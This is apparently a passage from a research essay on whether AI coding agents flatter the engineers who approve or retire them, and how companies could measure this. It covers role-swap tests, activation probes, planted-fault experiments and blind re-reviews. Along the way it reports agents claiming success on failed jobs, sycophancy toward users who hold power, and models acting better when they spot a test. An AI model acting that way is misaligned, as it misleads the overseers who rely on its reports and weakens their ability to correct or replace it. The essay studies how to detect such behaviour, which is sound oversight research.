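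No published study seems to have varied the user's power over the model like this. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. It tested seven models on 200 posts about personal conflicts, presented first as a stranger's account to evaluate and then as a message from the user. When a model had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Shifts in the opposite direction were much rarer.

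Some of this drop may come from a difference in what the models were asked to do. They were asked to evaluate the stranger's behaviour but not the user's, and it isn't necessarily sycophantic to avoid criticising someone who hasn't asked for it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reduces this problem by having the model choose between two answers in both conditions. Models were more likely to accept an argument against their own answer when a user raised it in conversation than when they saw both answers side by side. So models can judge the same content differently depending on whose it seems to be, which makes it plausible that power matters too.

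If a role-swap test found a gap, it wouldn't prove that the agent was trying to protect itself. People write politely to their bosses, and a model could have learned this from ordinary text or from training on raters' verdicts. The gap also wouldn't show that the praise influenced the manager, who might not notice the praise.

### Evidence from real conversations

Logs of ordinary use avoid the artificiality of a test. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs or to let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened to the person afterwards.

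Severe risks were rare, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude seldom invented the falsehood and mostly validated what the user already believed, sometimes in emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development.

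The researchers also examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many had expressed regret.

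This supports the argument's first premise, since it suggests that an approval signal can reward a model for misleading the person who gives it, as long as she doesn't find out. But the evidence is only correlational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it had little effect on the rate of disempowering replies.

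A company could study its own agent's messages in a similar way, by checking whether the agent writes differently to people who can approve its work than to colleagues who can't. Approvers probably see different work from everyone else, so the comparison would be less controlled than a role-swap test. But similar gaps in both would be much more convincing than a gap in either alone.

### Reading a model's activations

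Activations, the internal numbers that Kirk and colleagues adjusted to make a model warmer, can also help people monitor it. A probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a probability, such as the chance that a report overstates the agent's work. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small open models. They collected 3,210 jobs, many of which the agent couldn't complete as instructed, for example because it couldn't read the file it needed. In 940 cases, the agent failed but reported success.

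The probes identified these cases slightly more accurately than the best model judge, by 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could also give a warning before the agent wrote its report. When a warning prompted the agent to recheck its evidence, overstated reports fell by an average of 41%.

This is promising, but some of the probes' success may have come from recognising failed jobs rather than overstatement. All the overstated reports came from failed jobs, while many of the accurate ones came from successful jobs.

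Each lever might need its own probe. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that excessive praise and excessive agreement come from separate mechanisms inside a model, in which case a probe for one could miss the other. To avoid labelling a model as sycophantic when it agrees with a user's mistake out of ignorance, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines its behaviour only on questions that it answers correctly when asked neutrally.

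Researchers could add a probe to the role-swap test, training it to recognise when a model represents its reader as someone who can retire it. They could then check whether praise increases with the probe's reading, a link that counting words alone can't show. A strong link would make ordinary politeness a less likely explanation, but it wouldn't establish that the praise has a purpose. This test requires access to the model's internals, which usually only its developer has.

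### Behaviour that tests can miss

Averages can hide behaviour aimed at a few people, which helps explain how the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained could pass standard tests. If an agent works with 20 reviewers and praises one of them 40 percentage points more often than the rest, the team's average rises by only 2 points, which would be easy to dismiss as noise. A tester could instead collect many replies to each of several reviewer profiles and look for the largest difference. With 20 profiles, the largest difference will often be large by chance, so the tester would need to retest that profile with new replies.

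Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. A message like "I can have you retired" makes this more likely. A job title in an email signature or an approver's name in the project settings would reveal the sender's power more naturally. Realistic wording also helps. Seven people did worse than chance at telling EUDAIMONIA's rewritten messages from real ones, though a model might notice patterns that people miss. If an agent praises its approvers far more in everyday logs than in a role-swap test built from the same kind of work, the company should trust the logs.

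## Measuring whether overseers' decisions change

The role-swap test could show that an agent flatters the people with power over it, but the flattery might not affect what those people decide, which is the subject of the argument's third premise. Approval rates in ordinary use can't test that premise, since an agent that writes warmer notes may also write better code. A randomised experiment could test it by varying the warmth of the notes while everyone reviews the same code.

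### The same work with different notes

Suppose 112 engineers who review a coding agent's work as part of their jobs join a study. The researchers prepare 40 code changes and plant a fault in ten of them, such as a missing permission check or a date that breaks in another time zone. They test the other 30 thoroughly, because a reviewer who caught a fault they had missed would seem to be raising a false alarm.

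Each change comes with one of two notes. The plain note lists what the agent changed, which tests it ran and which of them failed. The social note gives the same facts but also thanks the reviewer for her earlier comments, calls the change "ours" and mentions that two other agents have recommended approval. The researchers give plain notes to a randomly chosen half of the engineers and social notes to the rest. Every engineer then approves or rejects each of the 40 changes.

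Random assignment should spread strict, tired and experienced engineers about evenly between the groups. If the groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the notes almost certainly caused the difference.

Giving every engineer both warm and plain notes would take fewer people, since the researchers could compare each engineer with herself. But goodwill from a warm note could affect how she treats a later plain one, so it's safer to give each engineer only one kind.

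This version wouldn't show which part of the social note mattered. To separate the effects of thanks and endorsements, the researchers could use four groups of 28: plain notes, thanks only, endorsements only, and both. Half of the engineers would still see thanks and half would still see endorsements, so the estimates would be about as precise as before, provided that neither changes the other's effect. Testing selected information would still require a separate comparison between the agent's summary and the full record.

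An afternoon of reviewing is also too short to test loyalty that builds up over months. The researchers could give engineers a warm or a plain version of the same agent for six months, then switch everyone to plain notes for a final week with planted faults. If engineers who had used the warm version still let more faults through, that week's notes couldn't be the reason. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this is practical, since 89% of its participants finished. The researchers could also copy its farewell choice, which tested attachment by what people did.

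### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can report fewer faults because she finds fewer or because she has become more lenient. Signal detection theory separates the two using the hit rate, which is the share of faulty changes she flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes she flags.

Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she distinguishes faulty work from sound work, with zero meaning that she is guessing. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion she needs before she flags something. At zero, she is as likely to miss a fault as to flag sound work. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative one means she is quick to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

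d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28.

Suppose engineers with plain notes catch 80% of the planted faults and wrongly flag 10% of the sound changes:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1

c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

Suppose engineers whose notes include praise catch 70% and wrongly flag 5%. The table compares them with a third invented group, who get plain notes but work in a noisy office.

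| Group | Faults caught | Sound work wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notes | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Notes with praise | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Plain notes, noisy office | 70% | 15% | 1.6 | 0.26 |

The engineers who got praise can tell good code from bad as well as ever, but they have become lenient and need more convincing before they object. The engineers in the noisy office miss just as many faults because they are worse at spotting them. A manager who counted only missed faults would see no difference between the groups, even though the first needs different notes and the second needs a quieter office.

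Carelessness can look partly like leniency. Suppose an engineer with plain notes approves one change in eight without opening it and reviews the rest as carefully as before. She would then catch 70% of the faults and wrongly flag 8.75% of the sound changes, for a sensitivity of 1.9 and a criterion of 0.42. To tell carelessness from leniency, the researchers could record which files she opened, or ask her to write private notes on anything suspicious before she gives her verdict. If a fault appears in her private notes but not in her review, she saw it and let it pass.

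With only ten faults, an engineer may also catch them all. Her hit rate is then 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds a half to her hits and one to the number of faults, which makes her hit rate 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

#### When leniency is an improvement

Leniency can sometimes help the company. Suppose 20 out of every 100 changes are faulty. Engineers with plain notes would miss four faults and make eight needless objections, while those who had received praise would miss six faults and make four needless objections. The praise therefore does harm overall only if a missed fault is more than twice as harmful as a needless objection. That is very likely for a payment system and less likely for the colours on an internal web page.

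A company that finds a shift in the criterion should therefore work out how much harm the shift does before deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

Other researchers have recommended signal detection for human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task and notes that poor motivation or training can make overseers worse at detecting trouble. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using different kinds of AI support may perform equally well overall but require different amounts of evidence before they decide.

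### How many overseers it would take

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it's real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. For a drop in the hit rate from p₁ to p₂, with an average of p, the number of faults that each group has to judge is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a drop from 80% to 70%, n is about 293.

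This formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but one engineer's ten verdicts will resemble one another because some engineers are stricter than others. If each engineer judges m faults and her results have a correlation of r, the researchers should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten faults each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9:

293 × 1.9 ≈ 557 judgements, or about 56 engineers in each group

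That calculation gives the figure of 112 engineers, who would also provide enough data on false alarms. Detecting a fall in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% takes about 434 independent judgements of sound work in each group. After the same kind of adjustment, that requires 56 or 57 engineers per group, each reviewing 30 sound changes.

Smaller effects take much larger trials to detect. If praise lowered the hit rate only from 80% to 77%, each group would need around 560 engineers, ten times as many. Few companies could run a trial that large alone. A trial with 20 reviewers that found no difference would therefore be very weak evidence that praise is harmless.

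### The closest published experiments

No published study seems to have used this design on professional overseers of AI systems. But researchers have tried most of its parts separately, and their results are useful for planning a full study.

The closest match is *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which varied the tone of an AI system's reasoning. The researchers showed each of 800 crowdworkers one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short story. They planted omissions, contradictions or invented details in many of the explanations, and randomly made the wording hesitant, neutral or confident. People reported an error 47% of the time when the tone was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their stated trust in the system was 2.7 on a seven-point scale in both cases.

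This is good evidence that wording alone can make people flag fewer problems without making them feel more trusting. But the two percentages seem to include explanations without errors, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Because the rate combines both kinds, a drop could mean that the confident tone made errors harder to notice, or that it made people less willing to flag anything. Confidence also isn't praise, and crowdworkers who judge a single explanation have no relationship with the system that wrote it.

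*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) has already used planted faults successfully in a study of coding agents. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed a series of programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. People found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at least four out of five. The study didn't vary the agent's manner, so the misses can't show whether that manner influenced people.

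These figures suggest that a hit rate of 80% is optimistic for many reviewers. If reviewers normally caught 40% of faults and praise lowered this to 30%, each group would need about 68 engineers instead of 56. Difficulty also varied widely, with people fixing one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, so both groups in an experiment should review the same faults.

The order of tasks may also matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but a visible failure may make people vigilant only briefly. Researchers who tell reviewers about each planted fault during the study might make them more vigilant and hide the leniency the study is meant to measure.

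An experiment with AI reviewers found an effect in the opposite direction. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, against the same customer reviews. The researchers varied how much the recommending system wrote about its own checking, from nothing to a long list of steps, and whether each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. The models caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the account's length. But longer accounts made some models reject more correct recommendations, and the most susceptible model's rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. The two leading models in the test barely changed. Labels sharply reduced the false rejections but didn't eliminate them.

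People may not react like these models, but an experiment on praise should likewise allow for the possibility that praise makes reviewers stricter. It should also use faults that are harder to find. If reviewers already catch 99% of the faults, the experiment can hardly measure an improvement and might miss a small increase in leniency.

### What overseers can't report

People often don't know what affected a decision, and sometimes don't remember the decision itself. Asking engineers whether an agent's friendliness affects them is therefore unreliable, though it would take much less work than measuring changes in their decisions.

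In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers, the same job that paid raters do. After each choice, Wu showed them the chosen answer on a new page and asked for a reason. In four trials per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the answer shown in its place, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

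Psychologists call this choice blindness. It may be less alarming than it sounds, because many of the choices were probably close. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and people have little reason to remember a choice they barely cared about. An engineer would surely notice if someone reversed her decision on a change she had spent an hour reading. But the study shows that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for a decision they never made. So an engineer who says she approved a change for its clean structure may be right, or she may have come up with that reason afterwards.

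Survey answers can also differ from what reviewers do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of 239 practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones and were more likely to withhold approval of AI-written code when uncertain. The paper notes that these are reported judgements, not observed reviews, and calls for controlled experiments on what affects approval.

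#### Noticing flattery

People notice some sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and their comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users recognised stock praise such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic", compared answers with other sources, and caught the chatbot contradicting itself when they rephrased a question. Some tested it deliberately, including one who proposed bad business ideas to see whether it would object. It supported them all.

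A user who proposes a bad idea on purpose is running an informal planted-fault test on the chatbot. This can show that the chatbot flatters, but not how much the flattery has already changed the user's mind. The forum posts also come mostly from people who noticed something, since those who didn't had no reason to post.

Noticing sycophancy may not do much to reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that people consulted about personal conflicts. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. According to research cited in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), some people become sceptical when they detect sycophancy, while others accept it. One described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

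A questionnaire can show whether reviewers like an agent or would miss it, but it can't replace counting the faults they let through.

### Independent re-checks in Gujarat

A company can also learn a lot by having someone repeat a sample of its ordinary reviews. The best precedent comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who wanted to be hired again had a reason to report low pollution.

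All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and the researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
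- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The researchers also sent the technical staff to some of the plants under the old system, to check how honest its audits were. Under that system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, but the technical staff found on their repeat visits that 59% were. Many of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

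The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely, and the plants polluted less in response. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher readings under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Gujarat already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but that rule seems to have been too weak alone, since the old system still produced false readings.

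These auditors had money at stake, so the 29% can't be used to estimate how affection for an AI agent might affect an overseer. But the re-checking method also applies to AI oversight. It gave the researchers an independent measurement to compare with each report and, by Tirole's reasoning, made hiding bad news riskier for the auditors. Code is easier to re-check than a chimney's emissions because it stays the same between checks.

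### Measures for everyday use

#### Blind second reviews

A company could randomly pick one in five reviewed code changes and send them to a second engineer who has never worked with the agent. She would see the code and the test results but not the agent's name, its notes or the first engineer's verdict. The two engineers will sometimes disagree by chance, so the company should check whether the first engineer approves changes that the second rejects more often than the reverse.

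Suppose a second group of engineers reviews 200 changes, rejecting 30 that the first group approved and approving 12 that the first group rejected. If the two groups were equally lenient, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The first group is therefore probably more lenient, but its engineers may have had a good reason, such as a fact in the agent's notes. Testing the 30 disputed approvals would show how many were faulty.

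Repeating this with human-written code would help. If first reviewers are just as lenient towards human colleagues, the cause is probably ordinary team loyalty or a rush to release, not anything the agent did.

#### Rotation

Moving reviewers between agents at random times would let a company compare newcomers with people who have reviewed the same agent for months. The long-standing reviewers should know where the agent tends to go wrong, so if they catch fewer planted faults than newcomers, something has outweighed that advantage. Studies of factory audits leave open whether returning auditors report fewer problems because there are fewer to find. Planted faults would also answer that question.

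Reviewers who rotate in take time to learn a system, so they may miss faults at first. A company could start by rotating only a few reviewers.

#### Approval over time

Records of past reviews are the easiest data to obtain. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews of AI code.

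Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably growing used to the agents and inspecting less. That may be right, but approved changes naturally attract fewer comments than rejected ones, so the fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. They also had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. All four main agents received updates in 2025.

Approval rates alone can also make attentive users look inattentive. Wu and colleagues cite data on Claude Code showing that experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. A company that tracks approvals should therefore also record interruptions, time spent and later defects. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look.

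#### Imaginary retirements

Real decisions to retire an agent are rare, so a company would have to wait years to collect enough of them. It could instead give engineers a series of imaginary ones. Each engineer reads the test results of a current agent and a possible replacement, then recommends keeping or switching. In some cases the current agent is the one she uses, and in others it is unnamed.

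Suppose engineers typically give up an unnamed agent once the replacement scores three points higher, but give up their own only if the replacement scores eight points higher. Some of that five-point difference is reasonable, since switching takes time and effort. The company could estimate how much by asking the same question of engineers who had used a plain-mannered version of the agent for just as long. If those engineers want a six-point advantage, the warm manner probably accounts for the other two points.

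People may be more willing to retire an agent in an exercise than in practice. The exercise would be more realistic if the company truthfully told engineers that their answers would count in the next real decision.

### Earned trust

An agent's approval rate can rise by exactly the same amount whether its work improves or its reviewers soften. Suppose 70% of an agent's changes are sound, and its reviewers catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound work. They will approve 69% of its changes:

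(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.20) = 69%

If praise makes the reviewers lenient, so that they catch 70% of faulty changes and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, approvals rise to 75.5%. The same rise would occur if the reviewers stayed strict and the agent improved until 79% of its changes were sound. Planting faults would distinguish the two cases, because lenient reviewers would catch 70% of them and strict reviewers 80%.

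Outside an experiment, even planted faults can give a misleading measure of influence, because an engineer has good reason to object less readily to an agent that seldom makes mistakes. A faint warning sign in such an agent's work is more likely to be a false alarm. The formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* depends on the ratio of sound work to faulty work. When the share of sound work rises from 70% to 79%, that ratio rises from 2.3 to 3.8, so she should want evidence about 1.6 times as strong before she objects. She would then miss a few more planted faults even if the agent had not swayed her. The randomised experiment avoids this problem because both groups see the same work from an agent with the same record.

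In everyday use, a company can watch what happens when something changes:

| Change | If reviewers' trust is earned | If the agent has influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| A new version makes more mistakes | Approvals fall once the mistakes come to light | Approvals stay high |
| The agent's notes become plain, with the same facts | Approvals hardly change | Approvals fall |
| The agent starts on an unfamiliar kind of work | Reviewers check more closely | Reviewers stay as lenient as before |
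| A blind second reviewer looks at approved work | She agrees with most of the approvals | She rejects noticeably more |

None of these is conclusive alone. Approvals could stay high after a bad update because nobody has found the mistakes yet, and they could fall after a change of tone because people dislike surprises. If all four pointed the same way, it would be hard to explain them without influence.

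User satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each person one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree with almost everything. In a separate test where a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version got 82% of questions right, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Yet people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

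In one of the studies, 198 people used the chatbots to improve their own emails. A grader that didn't know which version each person had used found no clear difference in the quality of the final drafts. The other study, of 200 people discussing public policy, found no clear difference in how often they changed their opinions. So the chatbot's manner affected people's ratings more obviously than what they did, which is mildly reassuring for the third premise. But each study had only about 50 people per version, too few to rule out a modest effect, and nobody was deciding whether to approve the chatbot's work.

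### Problems with the experiment

Engineers may review more carefully when they know researchers are watching. If everyone became equally careful, the comparison between plain and social notes would still be fair, but the extra care might overcome the leniency that praise normally causes, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain part of that rise, but knowing they had missed defects probably helped. A company could reduce the problem by planting a few faults every month until staff treated them as a normal part of the job.

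A second difficulty is that tone can carry information. A polite remark like "Sorry, I'm not completely happy with how this handles time zones" also shows the reviewer where to look. If the researchers delete it from the plain notes, they will be testing the effect of removing evidence as well as warmth. They could have several people list the facts in each pair of notes, and rewrite any pair whose lists don't match. The plain notes should also be as well organised as the warm ones, since Watanabe and colleagues found that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with more structured descriptions.

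Planting faults in people's work without telling them also raises ethical problems, because staff could reasonably feel that their employer had set a trap, and a planted fault that reached real users could do harm. The Gujarat experiment used a sensible compromise: auditors under the new system knew that someone would re-check one reading in five but didn't know which. A company could tell its reviewers that some changes will contain planted faults and that the wording of notes will vary, then explain the details afterwards. It should keep individual results out of performance reviews, and its release software should automatically block every planted fault.

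Getting meaningful consent is harder at work than in a university study because refusing an employer can be awkward. An outside ethics committee could approve the plan, and engineers could opt out without their managers knowing. But opting out would leave a gap in the results, because the engineers most attached to an agent might be the least willing to take part in a test of whether it had influenced them.
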